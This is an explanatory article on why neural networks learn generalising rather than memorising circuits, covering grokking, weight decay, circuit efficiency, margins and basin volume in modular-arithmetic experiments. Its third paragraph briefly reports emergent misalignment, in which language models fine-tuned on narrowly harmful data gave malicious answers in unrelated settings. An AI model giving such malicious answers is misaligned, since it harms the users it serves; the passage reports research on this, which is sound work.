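# Weight decay, circuit efficiency and basin volume: what decides which algorithm a neural network learns

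## What are the two explanations meant to explain?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to bring the network's answers on a fixed set of examples, the training data, closer to the right ones. Modern networks usually have many more weights than they need to fit the training data, and many different settings of the weights fit it. Only some of these settings generalise, meaning that they also give right answers on new examples. Deep learning theorists have long asked why training so often ends in a setting that generalises. Weight decay and basin volume are two proposed explanations.

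Training lowers the training loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones on the training examples only. Two networks that give the same answers on those examples have the same loss, even if they compute the answers differently, so something other than the loss must determine which one training produces. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that such networks behave differently on new inputs because their internal algorithms differ.

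This matters to anyone who hopes to infer a network's mechanism from its performance and training. A good score rules out only the mechanisms that fail on the tested inputs, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider standard testing insufficient to assure safety. For example, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes language models that, after further training on narrowly harmful data, gave malicious answers in unrelated settings, although they could also learn the narrow task alone. According to Soligo (2025), the general solution lowered the training loss more effectively with smaller weights than the narrow one did, and perturbations damaged it less.

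### Loss, weight decay, circuits and basins

Most experiments on this question use classifiers, networks that pick one answer from a fixed list. For each input, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every possible answer and picks the answer with the largest logit. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the usual loss (cross-entropy) is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, averaged over the training examples.

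A network that already gets every training example right can still lower this loss by making its logits larger. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one's logit is higher by 2. Its probability is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the network doubles both logits, the difference becomes 4, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss drops to 0.02. The loss never reaches zero, so larger logits always reduce it further, and networks typically produce larger logits with larger weights.

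Weight decay works against this growth. All the weights of a network together form one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights, and the parameter norm is the distance of that point from the origin. Weight decay pulls the point toward the origin throughout training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write it as a penalty added to the loss:

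total loss = cross-entropy loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

The constant α sets the strength of the weight decay. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights reduce the first term and smaller weights reduce the second. These two effects balance at any minimum of the total loss.

Varma and colleagues use "circuit" loosely to mean an internal mechanism that maps inputs to logits. One network can contain several circuits, each contributing to the final logits. A memorising circuit gives right answers only on the training examples, while a generalising circuit also gives them on unseen examples.

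If the loss is the height of a landscape over the space of all weight settings, a basin is a connected region where the ground stays low, and its volume is the amount of weight space it takes up. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses "basin" for a larger region, all the settings from which training would descend to low loss.

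### Modular addition and grokking

Much of the evidence comes from small arithmetic problems, above all modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number. On a clock, for example, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. The full addition table modulo 12 has 144 entries. An experimenter trains a network on some of them and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as a bare symbol, with no hint that 7 comes just before 8. It can fit the training entries by storing each answer separately or by finding a procedure that works for the whole table, but only the procedure lets it work out the entries it hasn't seen.

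In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on a dozen tables of this sort. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Accuracy on the training half came close to 100% within 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there approached 100% only near one million. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

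The delay was shorter with larger training sets, and the two accuracy curves rose closer together. On a table of permutations of five objects, when the training set held around 25 to 30% of the entries, each 1% reduction in the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%.

Other runs by the same group show that a network can fit its training data perfectly without generalising. The group replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training entries with answers from other entries, and the networks still reached 100% training accuracy. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks failed to generalise within the allotted steps even when trained on 95% of the table, and had in effect just memorised those entries. Since the networks could easily memorise their training data, the need to fit it cannot explain why they generalised on the other tables.

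This first paper offers some support for both later explanations. Of all the changes to training that Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most, more than halving the amount of data needed for generalisation compared with most of the alternatives. They also measured sharpness, roughly how steeply the loss rises around a solution, in networks trained from different random starts on the permutation table. Networks at flatter solutions did better on unseen entries, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between sharpness and accuracy. That test was preliminary and covered only one table, and the correlation doesn't show whether flatness causes generalisation or merely accompanies it. The million-step run on division complicates the weight decay result, because the group had switched weight decay off in that run to show how late generalisation can begin.

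### The Fourier circuit and the three phases of training

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network computes after it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in today's language models, on addition modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data and trained with weight decay for 40,000 epochs, or passes through that data. The network generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

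The circuit they found treats addition as rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113 and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. The whole number k, the frequency, fixes how many times the numbers wind round the circle. To add a and b, the circuit has to add their angles, and it does so through the identities taught in school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

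sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For each candidate answer c, it then computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and some wrong answer would always score cos(2π/113), about 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. The network adds the waves of five key frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere, so the right answer scores clearly higher than the others.

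A weighted sum of these five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the key frequencies from the logits, the loss rose significantly. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. These interventions are stronger evidence than a good fit alone because they show that the network's performance depends on the waves.

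Knowing the finished circuit, the group could look for traces of it earlier in training. At each stage they computed one loss from logits that contained only the key frequencies, and another, on the training data, from logits without them. Training fell into three phases:

- Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400). Training loss falls, and it falls even without the key frequencies. The network fits its data by other means, and test loss stays high.
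- Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). Training and test loss both stay flat, yet the training loss without the key frequencies rises. The network's answers on the training data depend more and more on the Fourier circuit. The sum of the squared weights declines.
- Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The memorising components disappear, the sum of the squared weights drops sharply, and test loss suddenly falls.

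The jump in test performance therefore comes at the end of a gradual process, well after the generalising circuit has formed. Nanda and colleagues attributed both later phases to weight decay, since the completed Fourier circuit performs the task with smaller weights than the memorising one. Varying the weight decay gave stronger evidence for this than the timing alone. Reducing it delayed grokking considerably, and networks trained without any regularisation (weight decay or other methods of limiting overfitting) did not grok.

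That last result seems to conflict with the million-step run by Power and colleagues, in which a network grokked without weight decay. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because Power's network had two layers, learned division and trained for far longer, while Nanda's main network had one layer, learned addition and trained for 40,000 steps. Still, anyone who claims that weight decay causes grokking has to explain Power's run.

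### Different algorithms with the same accuracy

A test set can show whether a network has memorised or generalised, but two different generalising circuits can score equally well on it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that those with 100% accuracy on unseen pairs did not all use the same procedure. Some used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. Others used a method they call the Pizza, in which the network averages the two points on the circle and finds which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the difference as Clock circuits adding angles and Pizza circuits adding vectors.

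The two methods produce different logits. A Pizza logit equals the Clock logit times an extra factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which shrinks toward zero when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint falls close to the centre. A single Pizza circuit is unreliable on such pairs, but networks compensate by running several at different frequencies, so the weakness doesn't show in overall accuracy. Networks can also learn other methods, since only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy on unseen pairs arranged the numbers in the kind of circles that both methods require.

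How different these algorithms are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number within a known range from its remainders on division by several smaller numbers, no two of which share a factor. On that reading, they are two implementations of one abstract procedure. Someone who wants to know what a particular set of weights computes would still have to find out which implementation is present, and accuracy can't show this because it is the same for both.

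### The norm argument and the volume argument

In Varma and colleagues' version of the norm argument, when several circuits fit the training data, weight decay favours the most efficient one, meaning the one that needs the smallest parameter norm to produce a given logit. A memorising circuit has to store something for nearly every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already covers the new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. Grokking follows if the memorising circuit is quicker to learn but the generalising one is more efficient, because the network memorises early and later training shifts it towards the generalising circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, includes this competition between circuits in its summary of grokking.

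The volume argument explains the outcome by how much of weight space each kind of solution fills. If training reaches low-loss settings roughly in proportion to their share of that space, it will nearly always end in the kind of solution with the largest share. In high dimensions the shares can be extremely unequal. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives the basic arithmetic: a minimum that is twice as flat along each of N weights has 2 to the power N times the volume, or about 10³⁰ times for 100 weights. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) gives an early version of the argument, in which the basins of good solutions are so large that a random starting point almost certainly lies in one of them. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), credit the name "volume hypothesis" to 2022 work by Chiang and colleagues. They define it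 as the claim that, among weight settings with no training errors, those that generalise well fill a large volume. The argument doesn't require a penalty on large weights. In Scherlis and Belrose's description, the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) only has to bring the loss down, and the network's architecture makes simple functions abundant among the settings the optimiser can reach.

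## How does weight decay choose between circuits?

Varma and colleagues apply the balance between cross-entropy loss and weight decay to each circuit in the network separately. An efficient circuit produces larger logits from the same norm, so even after the network has fitted all its training examples, training can reduce the total loss by weakening the inefficient circuit and strengthening the efficient one. The logits on the training data, and therefore training accuracy, can stay the same during this shift, but test accuracy changes because the two circuits produce different outputs on unseen inputs.

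According to Varma and colleagues, three ingredients together are enough to produce grokking:

- The network can form a generalising circuit as well as a memorising one, and both do well on the training data.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly, so the memorising circuit is the stronger one early in training.

Varma and colleagues list as an open puzzle why generalising circuits take longer to develop. They also assume that there are no intermediate circuits that generalise partially and are moderately efficient. If there were many of these, test accuracy would climb gradually instead of jumping. They expect language models to contain many families of circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies, which is one reason to be careful about applying their account of arithmetic tables to language models.

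### A toy model with two circuits

To check that the three ingredients suffice, Varma and colleagues built a simulation that uses two fixed lookup tables in place of a real network's circuits. Both tables give the right answer on training inputs. On test inputs, the generalising table is right and the memorising table is confidently wrong. Training adjusts only the tables' strengths, w_G for the generalising one and w_M for the memorising one. On a training input, the right answer has a logit of w_G + w_M, and the other 112 possible answers have logits of zero. On a test input, the right answer has a logit of w_G and one wrong answer has a logit of w_M, so the model's choice switches from wrong to right when w_G overtakes w_M. A gradual shift in strength can therefore cause a sudden jump in accuracy.

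The simulation must also make one table slower to learn. Each strength is therefore the product of two numbers, both adjusted by training. The gradient on each number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows the growth of the product. The two numbers start at 0 and 1 for the memorising table and at 0 and 0.005 for the generalising table, so the memorising strength grows 40,000 times as fast in the first step.

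With all three ingredients, the simulation produced the usual grokking curves. The generalising strength began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, then replaced the memorising strength while the total norm fell. When Varma and colleagues made the generalising table less efficient than the memorising one, its strength never grew and the test loss stayed high. When they let both tables learn at the same speed, the test loss fell with the training loss, without delay. They didn't run a version without a generalising table, which would have had no source of right answers on the test inputs.

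The final strengths follow from a short calculation. Consider a network with κ layers and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU units). Multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. Conversely, multiplying the output by w takes weights that are w^(1/κ) times as large. Varma and colleagues use the same rule for each circuit in the toy model. If P is a circuit's norm at strength 1, its norm at strength w is w^(1/κ)·P, and the weight decay penalty is proportional to

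P_G²·w_G^(2/κ) + P_M²·w_M^(2/κ)

A lower P means a more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues compare circuits by P because it stays the same as a circuit grows stronger, unlike the more obvious measure, the logit divided by the norm, which generally changes.

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the sum w_G + w_M, so that sum can be held fixed while looking for the split with the smallest penalty. If both strengths are above zero at that split, moving a tiny amount from one circuit to the other must leave the penalty unchanged. The two marginal costs are then equal:

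P_G²·w_G^(2/κ − 1) = P_M²·w_M^(2/κ − 1)

For κ below 2, rearranging gives

w_M / w_G = (P_G / P_M)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

With P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1, the exponent is 2 and the ratio is 1/4, so the more efficient circuit gets four-fifths of the total strength and the other gets one-fifth. For κ of 2 or more, the penalty is lowest when the more efficient circuit gets all of the strength. The table shows the penalty for different ways of dividing a total strength of 10, with the same P_G and P_M.

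| w_G | w_M | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2 | **80** | 16 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 25 | 11.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 400 | 40 | 12.6 |

The difference comes from how much each additional unit of strength adds to the weight decay penalty. When κ is 1, each unit adds more than the one before, so the penalty is lower if the less efficient circuit supplies a little of the strength. When κ is 4, each unit adds less than the one before, which favours concentrating the strength in one circuit.

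Varma and colleagues prove the result for any number of circuits that produce identical logits on the training data. When κ is below 2, each circuit's strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)), which gives the ratio above for two circuits. When κ is 2 or more, every circuit except the most efficient has zero strength. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, where the exponent is −3, so at the minimum the memorising table has an eighth of the generalising table's strength.

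The theorem identifies the lowest total loss but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it, and for κ above 2 it may not. In the κ = 4 column, a network that starts with pure memorisation has a penalty of 12.6. Moving 0.1 units of strength to the generalising circuit raises the penalty to 12.9, and it keeps rising until about 0.6 units have moved. Gradient descent, which takes small steps downhill, could therefore remain stuck at the memorising solution even though the generalising one has a quarter of the penalty. If κ is read as the number of layers, this would apply to networks with three or more. But the model is too simple to settle that, because it adds the squared norms of the circuits as if they never shared a weight. Varma and colleagues present it as a check on the three ingredients, not as a quantitative prediction about real networks.

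### Why the size of the training set matters

The experimenter sets the circuits' efficiencies in the toy model, but Varma and colleagues argue that in real networks they depend on the number of training examples. Suppose someone trains a network, adds one example to the training set and trains again. On average, the new network shouldn't be more efficient than the old one. If it were, it would have had a lower total loss on the original set too, and the first round of training should have produced it.

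A generalising circuit always gets the added example right, so the old network can stay as it is and keep its efficiency. A memorising circuit nearly always gets it wrong, and the network then needs additional weight to correct the answer.

Varma and colleagues suppose that memorising fewer than about five examples takes less weight than learning a general procedure. The weight needed to memorise grows with the number of examples, while the weight needed to generalise stays constant. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two are equal. Weight decay favours the memorising circuit below this size and the generalising circuit above it.

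Suppose, for example, that each memorised example needs its own weights, with squared norm s. Memorising D examples then takes a squared norm of P_M² = sD, and the critical size is P_G²/s. In the toy model with κ = 1, the ratio w_M/w_G equals the critical size divided by D, so a network trained on four times the critical number of examples would end with a memorising circuit a quarter as strong as the generalising one. The changeover becomes sharper as κ approaches 2. At κ = 1.9, exceeding the critical size by 10% reduces the memorising circuit to about a sixth of the generalising circuit's strength. Real memorising circuits may not follow this rule, but the argument only requires their squared norm to rise with the number of examples.

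According to the theory, training at the critical dataset size may either select one circuit or settle on a mixture that gives middling test accuracy. The theory doesn't depend on which circuit formed first, so a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on a dataset smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues later tested this prediction.

If a task has few possible inputs, the generalising circuit may not become more efficient than the memorising one even when the network trains on all of them. This could explain why the networks that Power and colleagues trained on 95% of the input pairs for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 failed to generalise, although those networks may equally have been unable to learn any generalising procedure.

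The theory also predicts that the critical size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The constant α multiplies the penalty on both circuits, so it cancels when the penalties are compared. It changes the total size of the logits, but not the proportion that comes from each circuit. In the toy model with κ = 1, P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, setting α to 0.005 gives strengths of about 6.5 and 1.6 at the minimum. Making α ten times as large reduces them to about 4.7 and 1.2, still in the ratio of four to one. Stronger decay can still make the transition happen earlier. If α is zero, every split has the same penalty, and this argument gives no reason to expect either circuit.

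The cancellation depends on the model's assumption that the norms of both circuits grow with their logits according to the same exponent. If the exponents differed, the circuit with the smaller norm at small logits could have the larger norm at large logits. The strength of decay would then affect the critical size by changing the total logit. An experiment that varies the decay therefore tests this assumption as well as the general idea that weight decay favours small weights.

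### The smallest norm and the largest margin

Efficiency has a more exact version for homogeneous networks, a broad class in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed number L. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. The margin on a training set is the smallest gap, over all the examples, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Scaling up the weights of a homogeneous network enlarges any positive margin, so a fair comparison has to take the norm of the weights into account. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) uses the normalised margin, which is the margin divided by the norm to the power L.

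In these networks, minimising the norm of the weights at a given margin is equivalent to maximising the margin at a given norm. If the weights have norm N and margin m, scaling them to norm 1 gives a margin of m/N^L, called the normalised margin. Scaling them to margin 1 instead gives a norm of N/m^(1/L), which is the normalised margin to the power −1/L. This norm therefore gets smaller exactly when the normalised margin gets larger.

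For instance, suppose one two-layer network has norm 2 and margin 8, and another has norm 3 and margin 9. The second has the larger margin, but its normalised margin is 1, while the first network's is 2. To reach a margin of 1, the first network needs a norm of about 0.71 and the second needs a norm of 1, so the first is more efficient. This comparison differs slightly from the one in the toy model, where Varma and colleagues compare circuits at the same average logit, because the margin depends only on the worst training example.

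*Regularization Matters* (2018) connects this equivalence to weight decay by proving that, for cross-entropy loss and a homogeneous network, the normalised margin at the minimum of the total loss approaches the largest possible value as the penalty on the norm goes to zero. With weak decay the logits become large, and the example with the smallest gap then contributes most of the loss. Among weight settings of equal norm, the one with the largest margin therefore has the lowest loss. The result applies to the weights that minimise the total loss, which training may not find, and to a vanishingly small penalty, whereas many grokking experiments use stronger decay.

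Gradient descent tends toward large margins without any weight decay. Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The norm of the weights grows without limit, and their direction approaches a KKT point of the problem of finding the smallest norm for a given margin. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but a better solution may exist elsewhere.

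This process can be extremely slow, since the norm grows only like a root of the logarithm of training time. Lyu and Li trained image classifiers on handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, and the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 and was still rising. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. Training can therefore favour efficient solutions even without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that an implicit effect of this sort adds to the effect of weight decay, which would explain why reducing weight decay delays grokking without always preventing it.

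These theorems don't directly cover the transformers that Nanda et al. and Varma et al. trained, because the softmax that converts attention scores into proportions isn't homogeneous. For those networks, the equivalence of norm and margin is at best a guide.

### Fast fitting and slow drift

Comparing solutions by their norm doesn't explain how training gets from one to another. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, explain this for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They prove that training has two phases when the weight decay strength α is very small. At first the weights follow almost the path they would take without decay, until they reach a connected set of solutions with the same low loss. Then, at times of order 1/α, they drift along this set in whatever direction reduces the norm fastest without leaving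 it.

The second phase is slow because the training loss is flat along the set. Only weight decay moves the weights there, and its pull is proportional to α.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows both phases. Its training loss is (u + v − 2)², so every point with u + v = 2 fits the data perfectly, and training starts at u = 3 and v = 1. The loss pulls the sum toward 2 at a rate of 4 and doesn't affect the difference, u − v. After about one unit of time the weights are close to (2, 0), a perfect fit with squared norm 4. Only weight decay shrinks the difference, in proportion to e^(−αt). With α = 0.001, the difference takes 1,000 units of time to fall to 37% of its initial value. The weights end up near (1, 1), where the squared norm is 2, and the training loss barely changes during this second phase.

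Boursier and colleagues observed the same behavior when they trained a model to fill in a 20-by-20 table from half its entries. The full table had rank 3, so three underlying patterns were enough to generate it, but the model could combine up to ten. With α = 0.001, the training loss fell to almost zero by about time 1, but the model was still using many patterns and predicted the missing entries badly. From around time 100, all but three of the patterns began to fade. By time 10,000, the model had recovered the true table, and the model's norm was much lower.

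Boursier and colleagues point out that their theorem is only about optimisation and doesn't imply that the test loss improves during the drift. For that, they rely on the common finding that smaller norms tend to go with better generalisation. The theorem also excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, such as modular addition with cross-entropy loss. In those tasks the weights would grow forever without decay, so the first phase would have no endpoint.

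*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) does cover classification, under different restrictions. Its results require homogeneous networks, large starting weights and weak decay. The change comes near time (log s)/α, where s is the factor that scales up the starting weights, and the paper proves that the change is sharp.

This timing comes from how the starting weights shrink. While the weights are very large, a tiny change in their direction has a big effect on the output, so the network can fit the data while barely changing that direction. It then behaves like a kernel method, a simpler model that learns only how much to count each of a fixed set of features, which here are determined by the random starting weights. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to s·e^(−αt). After time (log s)/α, when this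 factor falls below 1, the network can no longer fit the data without substantially changing the direction of its weights. At some moment soon afterwards, that direction comes close to a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. By one million steps the network had fitted the training data, but its test accuracy was still close to chance. It generalised within about ten million steps. With their decay of 0.0001 and learning rate of 0.002, the time 1/α is five million steps, which agrees with the theory at least in order of magnitude. Larger starting weights or weaker decay delayed the jump in test accuracy, and decay that was too strong eventually made training accuracy collapse.

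In the theorems of Boursier and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues, the delay comes from the slow shrinking of the weights. Varma and colleagues attribute it to the slow learning of the generalising circuit, and on arithmetic tasks they expect the cause to be something other than large starting weights. Both explanations could be right, since a network may need time to build a circuit and more time to shed the old one. An experiment could help distinguish them by halving the weight decay. This should roughly double the delay if the shrinking of the weights alone causes it, but have a smaller effect if building the circuit takes most of the time.

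### Does a smaller norm mean better generalisation?

Lyu and colleagues constructed a case in which weight decay makes a network generalise worse. Their two-class classifier multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. The multiplier for input k is u_k² − v_k², where u_k and v_k are trained weights. For a given multiplier, the squared norm of these two weights is smallest when one of them is zero, and it then equals the absolute value of the multiplier. Minimising the norm of all the weights therefore means minimising the sum of the absolute multipliers, which favours a few large multipliers over many small ones. Early in training, before weight decay takes effect, the model tends toward the ordinary Euclidean maximum margin, which usually spreads the multipliers over many inputs.

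Whether the change improves test accuracy depends on the data. In one task, only 3 of 100,000 input features mattered, and the model had 256 training examples. Ignoring constant factors, the theory predicts that the early solution requires about 300,000 examples to generalize and the late one about 100. The model did grok, and its test accuracy rose from poor to 100%.

For another task, Lyu and colleagues chose a random direction across all the inputs and separated the two classes by a wide gap along it. With 32 training examples, the early solution scored 100% on the test data, but after much longer training the accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, the level of guessing. They call this "misgrokking". Weight decay had worked as the theory predicts, but in this task the solution with the smallest norm wasn't the one that generalised. In Varma and colleagues' theory, the same is true when the training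 set is below the critical size.

The norm argument needs a task-specific reason why solutions with small weights generalise. In homogeneous networks, the norm alone can't explain this, because any classifier that exists at one norm also exists at every other. Lyu and colleagues make this objection to the idea that generalisation happens inside a "Goldilocks zone" of norms.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, offer an explanation for the case of modular addition. They study a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs, and measure the size of its weights by the largest single weight instead of the Euclidean norm. In one version of the task, the network picks the sum of two numbers modulo p. In the other, it is also given a third number and judges whether that number is the sum.

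Early in training, the network behaves like a kernel method, and Mohamadi and colleagues prove that such a method cannot learn the addition table from a small share of its entries. The inputs are bare symbols, so shuffling their names doesn't change how hard the task is for the network. The kernel method's fixed features would have to work equally well for every shuffled version of the table. If it trains on fewer than some constant fraction of all the entries, its expected squared error on the whole table is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. At realistic widths, the same method can still fit all the training data in the three-number version, which amounts to memorising. The proof covers squared error and leaves open whether the network must also pick wrong answers.

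Later in training, small weights lead to generalisation. For the three-number version, Mohamadi and colleagues show that with high probability every network that fits the training data with weights close to the smallest possible also generalises, once it has somewhat more than p² of the p³ possible examples. The proof bounds how many different functions a network with small weights can represent. If one of these functions fits enough random examples, it is very unlikely to be wrong on many of the others. So a network that fits that many examples but generalises badly must have larger weights, which matches the claim that memorising requires larger weights as the training set grows.

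The argument only works if a network with small weights can do modular addition. Mohamadi and colleagues constructed one by hand from waves like those in the Fourier circuit. It needs 8p hidden units, and no weight has to exceed 1, however large p is. When they trained networks with a very weak penalty on the largest weight, that weight also stayed about the same as p increased.

When the network's task is to pick the sum, a solution with a large enough normalised margin generalises from roughly p^(5/3) of the p² entries. The required share of the table therefore falls as p grows, and multiplying p by eight about halves it. The bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it can't predict the critical size for a particular table. It also doesn't prove that gradient descent will find such a solution.

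Mohamadi and colleagues measured the largest weight because of how AdamW works. AdamW is an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and Varma and colleagues used it to train their networks. Xie and Li had already shown that if AdamW converges while using the whole training set at every step, it ends at a KKT point of a problem that limits the size of each weight rather than the combined Euclidean length of the weights. Varma and colleagues define efficiency by that Euclidean length. Under AdamW, weight decay could therefore favour a solution other than the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

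## Have the predictions of the efficiency account been confirmed?

The main evidence for the efficiency account comes from four experiments by Varma and colleagues. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, the task that Nanda and colleagues had studied, using AdamW and the whole training set at every step. All four results agreed with their predictions, but the semi-grokking experiment couldn't have refuted the theory, because the theory also allowed for semi-grokking not to occur.

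### Norm and the number of examples

The first prediction is that a memorising circuit needs a larger norm to produce a given logit as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit doesn't. To measure the two separately, Varma and colleagues trained networks intended to contain only one kind of circuit. They trained the memorising networks on random answers, which follow no rule, and assumed that the memorising circuit accounted for the whole norm. They trained the generalising networks on large parts of the real table and checked that the waves of the Fourier circuit made up more than 95% of the size of the logits.

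Researchers tested the theory by varying the random start, the weight decay and the number of examples, then grouping runs with similar logits. Within these groups, the norm rose with the number of examples for memorising networks but stayed flat for generalising ones. These two trends are the most direct support for the theory because its argument for a critical dataset size depends on them.

The trends describe averages over runs that varied widely. Among the generalising networks, larger norms visibly went with larger logits only when comparing runs with the same random start and dataset size. Varma and colleagues suspect that different starts lead to different key frequencies, some more efficient than others. The memorising networks varied even more, and at the extremes some were more efficient than generalising ones. The theory predicts that memorisation is more efficient on small datasets,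 but the variation also means that two networks with the same training data can have different critical dataset sizes.

Random answers are an imperfect substitute for memorised sums. Since a + b equals b + a, a network that memorises real sums can store one answer for both orders, which it usually can't do with random answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, avoided this problem in their memorisation tests by giving both orders the same random answer. The difference is probably small near the critical size, because with 12% of the table in the training set, only about one example in eight has its reversed pair there too.

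### Ungrokking

For the second test, Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table and then continued training on a small part of it. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. When the remaining part was small enough, accuracy on the removed entries fell close to zero, a reversal they call ungrokking. Final accuracy changed sharply with the size of the reduced dataset. Accuracy also fell in many cases on nine other arithmetic and permutation tasks, often to nearly zero.

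Networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. These networks saw no new material and already answered every remaining example correctly, so fitting the data did not obviously require them to abandon the general procedure. The result counts against the idea that networks generalise late only because a good internal representation is hard to find, since these networks had already found one. It fits the claim that training favours memorising when the dataset is small, although a sharp threshold alone doesn't show that the parameter norm is the reason.

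The same experiments revealed a problem with the idea of a single critical size. Ungrokking networks reached about 70% accuracy at 800 to 1,000 examples, but a network trained from a random start needed about 2,000 to match that. According to the theory, the starting point shouldn't matter once training has settled. Varma and colleagues found that networks starting from the generalising solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks starting from random weights, which had therefore not reached the lowest loss available. They concluded that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits form.

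### The strength of weight decay

The third prediction is that the ungrokking threshold doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, because decay penalises both circuits in the same proportion. When Varma and colleagues repeated the modular addition experiment with different strengths of decay, the curves of accuracy against dataset size almost coincided. On the other nine tasks, the threshold was independent of decay in most cases but not all. This is a harder test than whether a threshold exists, because someone who knew only that weight decay helps networks generalise might expect stronger decay to preserve the general procedure on smaller datasets.

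Two later studies seem to disagree. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks learning addition modulo 97 grokked only within a narrow range of decay strengths. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes 7,560 training runs that used different learning rates and decay strengths but the same 368 of the 529 pairs modulo 23. Some networks memorised, some grokked, and others fitted the training data and later lost that fit.

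These results don't necessarily contradict the prediction, which concerns networks that have finished settling. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, the example memorising network had a learning rate of 0.87 and a decay of 0.000033, while the example grokking network had a learning rate of 2.36 and a decay of 0.00012. These runs used plain gradient descent, in which decay shrinks the weights at each step by the product of the two numbers. Decay therefore acted about ten times as fast in the grokking network, which reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs after 8,300 steps. If the speed of this shrinking determines how long grokking takes, as in the theorems of Boursier and colleagues, the memorising network might have needed about 80,000 steps. An experiment has to give weak decay enough time to test the prediction. These runs also used squared error, whereas Varma and colleagues used cross-entropy.

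### What weight decay does in AdamW

With plain gradient descent, a penalty on the squared norm has the same effect as shrinking every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. AdamW, the optimiser in Varma and colleagues' experiments, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so that all weights take steps of roughly similar length. It shrinks the weights separately, without this rescaling, so the result needn't minimise the loss plus a penalty.

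Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW converges, no weight ends up larger than 1/λ in magnitude, where λ is the decay strength. At a learning rate of η, the gradient step moves a settled weight by at most about η, and decay shrinks it by ηλ times its magnitude. These movements can cancel only if the weight's magnitude is at most about 1/λ.

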